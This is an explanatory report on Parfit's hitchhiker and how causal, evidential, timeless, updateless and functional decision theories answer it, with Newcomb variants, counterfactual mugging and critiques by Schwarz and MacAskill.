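# Parfit's hitchhiker in timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

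## The traveller in the desert and why two standard theories do not pay

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A traveller is dying in a desert. A driver offers to take her to town in return for money that she can hand over only once they arrive, and the driver is very good at telling whether people mean what they promise. Once she is in town, paying no longer benefits her. But if she would then keep her money, the driver will probably notice this in the desert and leave without her. Should she pay when she gets to town?

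Under causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two standard theories of rational choice, she should not pay. Three newer, closely related theories imply that she should: Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT). The story is older than these three theories, and its inventor used it for a different purpose.

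### Parfit's case and his verdict

Derek Parfit's original version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is milder than the one above because nobody dies. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver around and offers an unspecified "great reward" for a ride home. He can't pay on the spot, so he promises to pay when they arrive. But he is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise, and the driver can tell. He spends the night in the desert.

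The man would get home if he could decide, at the roadside, to keep his promise. Parfit argues that he cannot: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To decide to pay, the man must believe that he is capable of self-denial, and Parfit assumes that he would not believe this unless it were true. Without this assumption, a man who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay could convince the driver, ride home and keep his money.

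Parfit is discussing the Self-interest Theory here. It holds that each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. In the desert, a man who never does what he believes will be worse for himself fares worse than a trustworthy man would. Parfit denies that this refutes the theory, because the man is stranded as a result of his disposition, and the theory does not require him to keep that disposition. If he can make himself trustworthy, the theory implies that he would be irrational not to.

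Suppose he does, gets his ride, and pays. According to the Self-interest Theory, paying is still irrational. Parfit accepts this, and uses a second story to show that it is not absurd. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly mad, so that the robber can no longer sway him with threats or even torture. Taking the drug was rational, even though what the man does under its influence is irrational. So it can be rational to give oneself a motive, and irrational to get rid of it, even when acting on it is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

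Parfit also rejects one argument that keeping such promises is rational. If the man could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that keeping them is rational, the Self-interest Theory would imply that he should acquire this belief, and some philosophers have taken this to show that the belief is correct. Parfit objects that the belief contradicts the theory, so if the theory is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, its support for the belief gives no reason to accept it. He leaves open that keeping the promise might be rational on some other ground. He concludes only that the usefulness of being someone who pays does not by itself make paying rational.

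### What later writers changed

Yudkowsky's 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* introduced the dying traveller. She is out of water and close to death, she and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and the ride costs $100, to be withdrawn from a cash machine in town. The driver is Paul Ekman, a real psychologist known for reading tiny facial movements. The traveller says she will pay, but Ekman tells her that she is lying and drives off, and Yudkowsky comments, "If only you weren't so rational!"

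A year later, Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gave the driver a motive. The rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, so it is worth making for $100 but not for nothing. This driver wants to know only whether the traveller will pay once rescued, not whether the traveller is honest or deserving.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) raised the stakes and specified that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The price is $1,000, and death in the desert is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. The dollar amounts represent how much the traveller cares about each outcome. The rest of this report uses these figures.

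Parfit's stranger reads beliefs, and the driver in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 version detects lies. But Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, points out that a driver who wants money cares about the traveller's beliefs only as evidence of whether she will pay. If the driver thinks she will change her mind in town, her sincerity now gives the driver no reason to rescue her. The case therefore needs a driver who can reliably predict whether she will pay, and lie detection is one way to do that. This seems right, and it matters for the rest of the report. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves treat the driver as a predictor when they analyse the case.

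Greene also specifies that the traveller cares only about getting home and about her money, with no separate wish to keep promises or repay kindness, and that the driver cannot punish her for refusing to pay. Yudkowsky's discussion adds that paying must not improve her reputation with future drivers, since that would give her an ordinary selfish reason to pay. Many people's feeling that of course one should pay probably draws on considerations like these, and the question is much harder without them.

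### Two rules for choosing

CDT and EDT start from the same place. Both tell an agent to maximise expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, supposing the act] × [value of the outcome]

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the probabilities depend on the option under consideration, and that the theories differ over what kind of dependence counts. On EDT, an agent supposes an act by adding "I did this" to everything she already knows, reads off the resulting probabilities, and picks the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. On CDT, she supposes the act as an intervention. She imagines changing the act and whatever it causes while holding everything else fixed, and picks the act with the best expected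 effects.

Greene borrows an example to show the difference between the two kinds of supposition. If Shakespeare didn't write *Hamlet*, someone else did, because the play exists. But if Shakespeare hadn't written *Hamlet*, it is very doubtful that anyone else would have. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second.

The two rules usually agree, since an act is usually evidence of a good outcome only because it causes that outcome. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if they predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise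 left it empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

An evidential theorist reasons that if she takes only box B, it has a 99% chance of being full, so she expects $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the chance that B is full is 1%, and she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only box B. A causal theorist reasons that box B has some fixed chance *p* of being full, whatever she now does. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 to her, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so she takes both. The predictor has typically foreseen this and left B empty, so she leaves with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality.

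### The choice in town

Now put each of them in town, alive, at the cash machine.

The causal theorist considers what paying would bring about. Paying cannot cause the rescue, which has already happened, and the story rules out any effect on her reputation or any penalty for refusing. Paying would only leave her $1,000 poorer, so she refuses, as her reasoning in Newcomb's problem would suggest.

The evidential theorist's refusal to pay is more surprising. In Newcomb's problem, she turned down the $1,000 because doing so was a sign that she would be rich. Paying the driver looks like the same sort of sign, since drivers rescue most people who would pay, yet she still refuses.

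Evidential decision theory (EDT) also tells the traveller to refuse to pay, because it evaluates each act given everything she knows, and in town she already knows that the driver brought her there. In the desert, the probability of rescue was 99% given that she would pay and 1% given that she would not. In town it is 100% either way, so learning that she had paid would tell her nothing more about her survival, only that she was $1,000 poorer.

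The evidential theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem only because she cannot see inside box B. Greene describes the hitchhiker as an "open" Newcomb problem, in which the chooser learns the prediction before she acts. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison with what they call the transparent Newcomb problem, where both boxes are see-through. If the evidential theorist sees that box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking only box B yields $1,000,000, so she takes both. Before looking, she turns down the extra $1,000, although she knows she would take it whatever she saw. Greene finds this switch curious and counts it against EDT.

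Greene thinks the dispute between CDT and EDT is mostly irrelevant in cases like the hitchhiker. Followers of both theories pick whatever act is best given their situation when they choose, and the hitchhiker chooses whether to pay after being rescued.

### Back in the desert

Both theorists are intelligent enough to work out in the desert that they will refuse to pay once they reach the cash machine. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the problem to this foresight. Because the agent already knows how she will reason later, the driver will probably take her promise for a lie. She loses nothing by saying "yes" anyway, since the driver misses one lie in a hundred, but in the other ninety-nine cases she dies, so her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The paper also considers a driver who mistakes a refuser for a payer three times in ten,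 and the refuser's expected loss is still $700,000.

She needs precommitment, a way of binding herself in advance to an act that she would not choose when the time came. Suppose she has a device that, once switched on, will make her pay in town whatever she then prefers. She can now say "yes" truthfully. If the driver misjudges honest travellers as rarely as dishonest ones, she has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, an expected loss of $10,990. Both theorists would switch the device on, the causal theorist because doing so *causes* the driver to take her and the evidential theorist because it is strong evidence that the driver will. On these figures, the device is worth using as long as the driver judges correctly at least slightly more than half the time.

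So under both CDT and EDT, it is rational to bind oneself to pay but irrational to pay without having done so. These verdicts don't formally contradict each other. As Greene says, a traveller with a binding device faces a different decision problem, with an extra option that the traveller in the story lacks. A promise is no substitute, because she remains free to break it. Parfit's man is in the same position with his character, since he would gladly be trustworthy but isn't on that night.

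Philosophers disagree about whether the traveller's lack of any means of self-binding excuses the theories. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004, using cases other than the hitchhiker, that a decision rule is not to blame for disasters its followers would escape if they had such a means. Meacham replied in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it.

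### From a blog post to functional decision theory

The theories that favour paying developed over eight years, starting on the discussion site LessWrong. In a July 2009 post, Yudkowsky retold the hitchhiker problem and announced timeless decision theory (TDT). Under TDT, an agent chooses as if determining the output of the computation it is running, wherever that computation is run or predicted. He reported that the theory handled both the hitchhiker and Newcomb's problem, and that writing it up would take a long series of posts.

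On 13 August 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who saw little hope of that write-up appearing soon, posted his own proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009). It set out the idea later named UDT, in which an agent judges a response to an observation by its expected value over all the situations the agent first considered possible. The post does not discuss the hitchhiker. Its examples are a wager on a coin toss, an urn of coloured balls and a multiverse, so readers have to derive UDT's answer to the desert case.

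Yudkowsky's full paper on TDT followed in 2010. In it he called Parfit's story the best intuitive justification he had heard for considering the influence of one's dispositions when making a decision. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT, which has an agent ask which output of its decision function would yield the best outcome. They named TDT and Dai's post among its forerunners, and added an account of "subjunctive dependence", the relation between two systems that behave alike because both compute, or accurately model, the same function. They report that FDT outperforms CDT in Newcomb's problem, EDT in a puzzle about smoking, and both in Parfit's hitchhiker.

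## Choosing what a decision procedure outputs

The driver decides in the desert before the traveller decides in town, so paying cannot cause the rescue. But the rescue and the payment both depend on how the traveller makes decisions. Causal theorists accept this too, and the case for paying starts from it.

Suppose the hitchhiker would pay at the cash machine, even with nothing left to gain. If she knows herself well, she expects this while still in the desert, so she believes her own promise. The driver looks for signs of a lie, finds none, and takes her to town. If she would refuse to pay, she expects that too, and the driver usually detects the lie and leaves her in the desert.

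The driver judges whether the traveller believes what she says, and her belief is her own forecast of what she will do. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy therefore predicts payment with 99% accuracy only if she never misjudges herself. If she were right about her future conduct nine times in ten, the driver would be right about the payment only about 89% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that the agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival.

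Under both TDT and FDT, the traveller chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure, which starts this chain, and not just the movement of her hand at the cash machine.

### TDT's extra node

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky leads up to this idea with the example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to multiply 678 by 987 and show the answer at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. An observer has inspected both machines down to the transistors. She has not done the multiplication, but she knows the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

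She can reasonably give each answer a probability of 50%. The chance that both screens will show 669,186 is also 50%, rather than the 25% it would be if the screens were independent, and she should pay almost nothing for a bet that they will differ.

This is awkward for ordinary causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In such a diagram, two events with a shared history become independent once one knows everything about that history. If the observer knew exactly how two dice had left the thrower's hand, she would learn nothing more about one die by seeing the other. But although she knows everything physical about the calculators, she could still learn what the screen on Neptune shows by looking at the one in Mongolia, because she does not know the product. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the output of the computation 678 × 987, with arrows to both screens. The node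 represents the observer's uncertainty about that output, which behaves as if the two screens had a common cause. He does not claim that the number physically affects the calculators.

Yudkowsky then has the agent represent her own decision in the same way. His example is Andy, whose mind runs as software, so experimenters can copy him exactly. They copy Andy at 7 a.m., present the copy with Newcomb's problem, and fill box B only if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. He and his copy carry out the same computation, so they must make the same choice unless the hardware fails. In Yudkowsky's diagram, one node stands for the output of that computation, and arrows run from it to the copy's choice and to Andy's.

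Yudkowsky objects that causal theorists use one diagram for other people and another for themselves. He imagines a causal theorist called Bob who has watched a thousand of these games. When another player takes only box B, Bob confidently predicts that it is full. On his own turn, Bob removes the links between his choice and its causes, and treats the prediction as unrelated to what he chooses. Yudkowsky asks, "Why does Bob think he is a special case?" Bob could answer that a diagram which is right for predicting need not be right for choosing, and Yudkowsky grants that using his diagrams does not commit anyone to TDT.

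TDT itself needs a further rule, which is that the agent returns the output with the highest expected utility. For each output her computation might return, she calculates the expected utility of the world given that output, counting every place where the computation runs. The 2010 paper gives this rule in words and postpones the formal algorithm. Andy compares a world where he and his copy both take one box with a world where they both take two, and he takes one box.

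The driver doesn't run a copy of the hitchhiker, but Yudkowsky argues that accurate prediction doesn't require one. As a schoolboy, Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without doing the additions, and a good predictor could likewise reach Andy's answer by a shorter route. For a predictor who is only usually right, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction and attaches a probability of error. He calls his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks diagrams of this type are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. A driver who misses one lie in a hundred has to be modeled this way, so TDT's account of the hitchhiker is less secure than its account of Andy.

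### Subjunctive dependence and FDT's equation

Yudkowsky and Soares also use calculators to explain subjunctive dependence. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another will show the same, even if aliens built it and the two machines share no relevant history. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, what a scribe writes when she copies a calculator's display also depends on the sum, because she would have written something different if the answer had been different. The hitchhiker story contains both types of link. The traveller's forecast of herself resembles a second calculator, and the driver resembles the scribe who reads its display.

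FDT holds fixed anything that is merely correlated with the agent's decision. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would have left the one in Tokyo pink. FDT therefore differs from EDT in the smoking puzzle, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, an evidential theorist refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so she holds her risk of cancer fixed when she imagines smoking.

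The equations for CDT and FDT look very similar:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E( V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = x )

FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*) )

P is the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The letter x is what she has observed, and "Obs = x" means she takes that observation as given. V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable directly, recalculates everything the graph's arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest unchanged.

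A CDT agent applies "do" to Act, a physical event, while an FDT agent applies it to the output of her decision procedure. On the right-hand side of the second equation, FDT(P, G, x) is only the name of a variable in her model, so she can reason about it before she knows its value. Unlike the first equation, the second uses the observation x only as an input to the procedure. This difference doesn't matter in the standard Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing that bears on the prediction.

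### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

In the causal theorist's graph, arrows run from her predisposition to her act and to the prediction, and from the prediction to the contents of box B. When she sets Act to "one box", the "do" operator cuts the arrow from her predisposition to her act. The prediction is on the other branch and doesn't change, so taking two boxes always looks $1,000 better to her.

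The FDT agent replaces the predisposition in the causal theorist's graph with the output of her decision function, and applies "do" to that output. This leaves both arrows in place, so box B is full with probability 0.99 if she sets the output to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two boxes". Her expected winnings are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the evidential theorist's, so she takes one box. She gets these figures from a dependence in her graph, whereas the evidential theorist treats the act as evidence of what the box contains.

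An FDT agent can work out beforehand that she will take one box, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she still leaves the extra $1,000 because to imagine taking it, she must imagine her decision function returning "two boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty.

None of this involves backward causation. The predictor acted on an existing model of how the agent decides, and the agent's later act comes from that same way of deciding. Similarly, the driver reacts to the hitchhiker's face in the desert, not to anything that happens later in town. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that their agent does not believe her act sends any signal back to the earlier prediction.

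A critic can still object that the agent behaves as if she controlled an abstract function, which nobody does. One reply is that a causal theorist in a deterministic world has a similar problem, because she can really perform only one act, yet she chooses by imagining others. I think this reply shows that imagining alternatives is not by itself a delusion, but it doesn't settle which alternatives an agent should imagine.

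Yudkowsky and Soares say that causal theorists imagine the wrong hypothetical situations. They argue that imagining the act changing while the prediction stays fixed is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal theorists imagine any such thing. He says that when they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine that her decision function returns "one box" and that the predictor got her wrong. This is possible if the predictor errs one time in a hundred. Schwarz seems right, so the charge of incoherence against causal decision theory fails in that case. The two sides still disagree about whether the agent should let the prediction vary when she compares her options.

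### What separates TDT from FDT

TDT and FDT both have the agent choose an output, and their developers distinguish them by how they treat observations. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and in a draft of the paper Levinstein and Soares called it a successor to TDT and a generalisation of UDT. *MIRI/Open Philanthropy exchange on decision theory*, published by Bensinger, contains a 2021 conversation in which the researcher Abram Demski explained that FDT may or may not be updateless. He said, "Updateful FDT is basically TDT." A TDT agent takes her observations as settled before looking for the best output, while FDT is a wider family that does not require this.

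FDT and UDT also differ in emphasis. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Timeless Decision Theory*, which Demski last edited in February 2025, FDT keeps TDT's picture of logical facts acting somewhat like causes. Dai meant UDT to be closer in spirit to EDT and declined to co-author the FDT paper for that reason.

### Supposing what is logically impossible

The discussion so far has assumed the graph G, but it is not clear where G comes from. If FDT's procedure returns "pay" for the traveller's situation, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. But to compare paying with refusing, she must ask what would be true if the procedure returned "refuse", which means asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood.

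Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and shows what the world would be like if that sentence were true. They did not know how to define one, so they gave the agent a finished graph. Pearl had worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody had worked out how to infer graphs of other forms of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

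Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, argues that the gap is serious. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods in order to derive contradictions, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by assuming that there is one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if suppositions about FDT worked the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million dollars. He adds that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities, because that arithmetic may entail that her supposition is false.

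He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different answer in one problem than it actually does should hold its answer in a second problem fixed. For example, the traveller might wonder whether an FDT that refused to pay the driver would also break its users' promises to their friends. If it would, she could end up paying the driver for the sake of her friendships. The equation does not rule this out, because the result depends on which arrows the graph contains.

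Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the general worry and called it "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether an unproved conjecture is false, even though its falsehood may be a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to know only how this predictor's prediction would differ if her procedure returned something else, which is much less than a full theory of impossible suppositions. People are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

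The comparison with mathematicians helps only while the answer is unknown. In the 2010 paper, Yudkowsky says that once we have proved Fermat's last theorem, imagining it false leads to visible contradictions. His timeless agent avoids this because she has not finished deciding and allows at least a tiny chance that further thought will change her mind. But an FDT agent may have worked out her answer long before she acts, and must still be able to suppose the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and say she should imagine the opposite as we might imagine Fermat's last theorem being false, but this comparison doesn't explain how she can do so.

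In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm. A row of flashing lights might be adding numbers on one reading and doing something else on another. If so, there may be no fact about which other systems share the agent's decision function, and FDT's advice is then indeterminate wherever it depends on which systems do. Every decision theory relies on judgements it does not supply, such as the agent's probabilities, but FDT also needs a judgement about which systems share the agent's decision function, and its distinctive advice depends on that judgement.

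MacAskill also argues that FDT fails to recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A similar failure could arise in Parfit's hitchhiker. Suppose the driver judges the traveller only by her boots, because people who wear sturdy boots nearly always pay. This driver could be right 99% of the time. But the boots, like the lesion, do not model anyone's reasoning, so an FDT agent would hold the driver's judgement fixed and keep her money. FDT recommends paying only if the driver is accurate because of how the traveller decides.

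Lie detection seems to meet this condition, and the desert case may not need impossible suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't just suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A" in this problem, which is an ordinary supposition about a person and could have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled her actual function, so she would also have to imagine the prediction changing to match. But if she supposes that she was already a payer when the driver looked at her, the change in the driver's judgement follows by cause and effect.

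The simpler supposition fails where no such causal path exists. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two people in separate rooms who reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under FDT, each should cooperate. If the two came to reason alike independently, supposing that one had always been a cooperator changes nothing about the other, so changing both requires a supposition about the function they share.

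## Paying after the rescue: what it means not to update

At the cash machine, the traveller knows that the driver took her, which she didn't know in the desert. An evidential theorist refuses to pay because of this knowledge. A traveller who thinks of herself as setting the output of her decision procedure could apparently reason the same way. Her output did influence the driver's forecast, but the forecast came out in her favour, and returning "refuse" now won't undo the ride. So choosing an output isn't enough to justify paying. She also needs a reason to keep giving weight to the outcome in which the driver leaves her behind, even after learning that it didn't happen.

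### Does a timeless agent pay in town?

In his 2009 post *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky said that his theory works when other agents' behaviour is a direct function of the agent's own predicted choice, and that the hitchhiker's driver fits this description. He also described a problem that decision theorists now call counterfactual mugging. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over $1,000 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky was sure that the agent should pay, but he had no general theory that implied this, because she already knows that the coin came up heads.

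It is puzzling that one theory can handle the hitchhiker's case but fail with the coin, since the hitchhiker already knows she is in town. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that a timeless agent, "even without the updateless feature", reasons that she would have died in the desert if her algorithm had returned "refuse" for the decision in the city. She therefore gives refusing a very low expected utility.

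However, in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) define an "updateful" FDT, which treats outputs as logical causes but takes observations as given. They find that an agent following it takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Such an agent would also refuse to pay the driver once she reached town. If Abram Demski was right that updateful FDT is basically TDT, a timeless agent would refuse too.

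The disagreement seems to come from the order of two steps. Suppose the traveller first sets her output to "refuse" and then looks only at cases where she is in town. In those cases the driver has misjudged her, and refusing saves $1,000. Suppose instead that she first infers what she can from the rescue about things her output doesn't affect, such as how well this driver judges people. She then sets her output to "refuse" and recalculates everything that depends on it, including the rescue. The driver would then probably have left her, so she pays. Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs, which TDT adapts, allows both calculations.

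The second order also explains the trouble with Omega. The coin doesn't depend on her output, so it stays heads when she recalculates, and handing over $1,000 gains her nothing. She therefore pays the driver but refuses Omega, as Yudkowsky reported in 2009. But his texts don't specify the order. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) only lists starting ideas, and the 2010 paper, *Timeless Decision Theory*, states the decision rule informally.

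The second calculation also has a gap. Suppose the traveller was more than 99% sure beforehand that she would refuse. Finding herself in town then suggests that this driver has misread her, and a driver who misreads her would have abandoned her if she had been a payer. On that assumption refusing looks better, so her expectation that she would refuse leads her to refuse. Wei Dai's theory avoids this by leaving out the first step, in which she learns from the rescue.

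### Dai's algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It also has a list of programs, each describing a way the whole world might be, and some of these programs run S.

For each possible Y, the algorithm estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, then calculates the expected utility of the resulting histories. It returns the Y with the highest expected utility. A "mathematical intuition subroutine" supplies the estimates, but Dai left open how it would work. FDT has much the same gap, because its inventors could not say where its graph comes from.

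An ordinary Bayesian agent would first use X to rule out the programs that don't fit it, then rescale the probabilities of the rest. Dai's algorithm skips this step and may ignore a program only if the program never runs S on X and is logically independent of what S returns for X.

An agent that skips the step still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI draws balls from an urn of five red and five white, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The best output for each history of draws is the share of red balls among those remaining, which is the same probability a Bayesian would give. After a first red ball, that is four ninths.

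Dai's post works through counterfactual mugging, not the hitchhiker, but the desert case is easy to write as a program in the same style. In this program, the driver is "right" with probability 0.99 and "wrong" with probability 0.01, whatever the traveller is like. Death in the desert counts as zero and rescue as $1,000,000.

```
def P(driver):
    value = 0
    forecast = Predict(S, "in town")
    if driver == "wrong":
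        forecast = opposite(forecast)
    if forecast == "pay":
        value = 1000000
        if S("in town") == "pay":
            value = value - 1000
    return value
```

If S returns "pay" for the input "in town", the traveller ends with $999,000 when the driver is right and nothing when the driver is wrong. If S returns "refuse", she ends with nothing when the driver is right and $1,000,000 when the driver is wrong.

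Paying: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

Refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

So S returns "pay". Without a binding device, this traveller does exactly as well as one who switched one on in the desert. If the driver is right with probability *q*, paying has the higher expected value when *q* × $999,000 is more than (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000, which is true when *q* is above about 50.03%.

Most of the difference comes from the run in which the driver correctly predicts that S would refuse to pay. The traveller never reaches town in that run, so a Bayesian at the cash machine would have ruled it out. Dai's algorithm keeps it because the driver's forecast there depends on what S returns for the input "in town".

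### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's first version chose one output for the one input it had received. He changed this in February 2010 because of a game in which one copy of an agent sees the number 1 and another copy sees 2. Each must name A or B without communicating, and they win only if they name different letters.

The copy that sees 1 has to guess what its twin will do on seeing 2. They run the same code and have equally good reasons for either letter, so it may well conclude that they will both say the same thing. Dai's revised algorithm, often called UDT1.1, instead chooses a policy, a complete plan with one response for each possible observation. Two of the four policies here win. Both copies go through the same list and break the tie the same way, perhaps alphabetically, so they both settle on "A if I see 1, B if I see 2" and each gives the response for its own number.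 The older algorithm could also win if its mathematical intuition happened to assign the letters correctly, but the coordination would then come from that intuition.

The change makes no difference to the hitchhiker, who has only one observation to plan for. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to define FDT over policies, though their published equation selects a single act. They say the two versions give different answers only in certain problems with several agents.

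### How FDT handles the observation

FDT reaches Dai's answer by a different mechanism. An FDT agent's graph has a separate node for the output of her procedure on each observation she might make. A causal theorist takes an observation as given, but an FDT agent uses it to choose which of these nodes to set. When she finds herself in town, she sets the node for "in town" without conditioning the graph on her rescue, and the driver's forecast, which depends on that node, changes with it.

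Yudkowsky and Soares work this out for the transparent Newcomb problem. Their predictor fills box B only if it has predicted that the agent would take B alone *on seeing it full*. The graph has one node for her response to a full box and another for her response to an empty one, and the prediction determines which node sets her action. Suppose she sees a full box, and would take both boxes if B were empty.

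Taking only B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the extra $1,000, as she does when box B is closed, even though she can now see the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "precisely equivalent" to the hitchhiker, and the payoffs support this with one proviso. Taking B alone when it is full gives $1,000,000, compared with $999,000 for the traveller who pays. Taking both when B is full gives $1,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for the traveller who refuses. An empty B leaves $1,000, compared with zero for death in the desert. Each payoff is $1,000 higher than in the hitchhiker, so any rule that maximises expected utility ranks the options the same way. This assumes that an agent who finds B empty chooses to take the $1,000, whereas the abandoned traveller has no choice to make.

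Many people would pay the driver and still take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains this, since one story emphasizes a death in the desert and the other emphasizes money in plain view. They also note that refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. This seems the stronger explanation.

Updating can also lose an agent money in the transparent-box problem. The predictor knows that an evidential theorist will take both boxes if she sees that B is full, so it usually leaves B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she would pay for a blindfold, because the predictor is less likely to fill B if she can see inside it.

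### Updating and dependence are separate questions

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists policy selection and logical counterfactuals as two recent insights into decision theory. FDT combines them, so it is hard to tell which one leads the traveller to pay.

MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with what they call mechanised causal graphs. Alongside each ordinary variable, such a graph has a second node for the mechanism that sets it. The agent's act gets a node for her decision rule, which says what she would do on each observation, and the prediction depends on that rule. CDT and EDT evaluate the act and take her observations as given. The updateless version of each theory evaluates the decision rule and takes no observations as given. The verdicts come out as follows:

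| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who follows any updateless theory takes one box. This is true even of updateless causal decision theory, which relies only on physical causation, because the agent's decision rule is a physical feature of her that helps cause the prediction. Her decision rule also helps cause the driver's forecast in Parfit's hitchhiker, so an updateless causal theorist pays in town.

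Updateless CDT and FDT part only in the twin case, so the hitchhiker gives no special support to subjunctive dependence, FDT's most contested idea.

MacDermott and colleagues add that evaluating rules instead of acts achieves nothing by itself. If the traveller evaluates the rule "pay when in town" taking as given that she is in town, the rule only costs her $1,000. She also has to stop conditioning on the rescue.

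### When the payer gets nothing

Counterfactual mugging is a much harder case for updatelessness than Parfit's hitchhiker. With Yudkowsky's stakes and a predictor who never errs, an agent who would pay on heads averages 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and one who would refuse averages $0. In Dai's version, which has lower stakes, an AI starts with $100, can lose it on heads, and can gain $10,000 on tails. It ends with $5,050 on average if it would pay, and with $100 if it would refuse. UDT recommends paying in both versions, using the same sum over possibilities as in the hitchhiker case.

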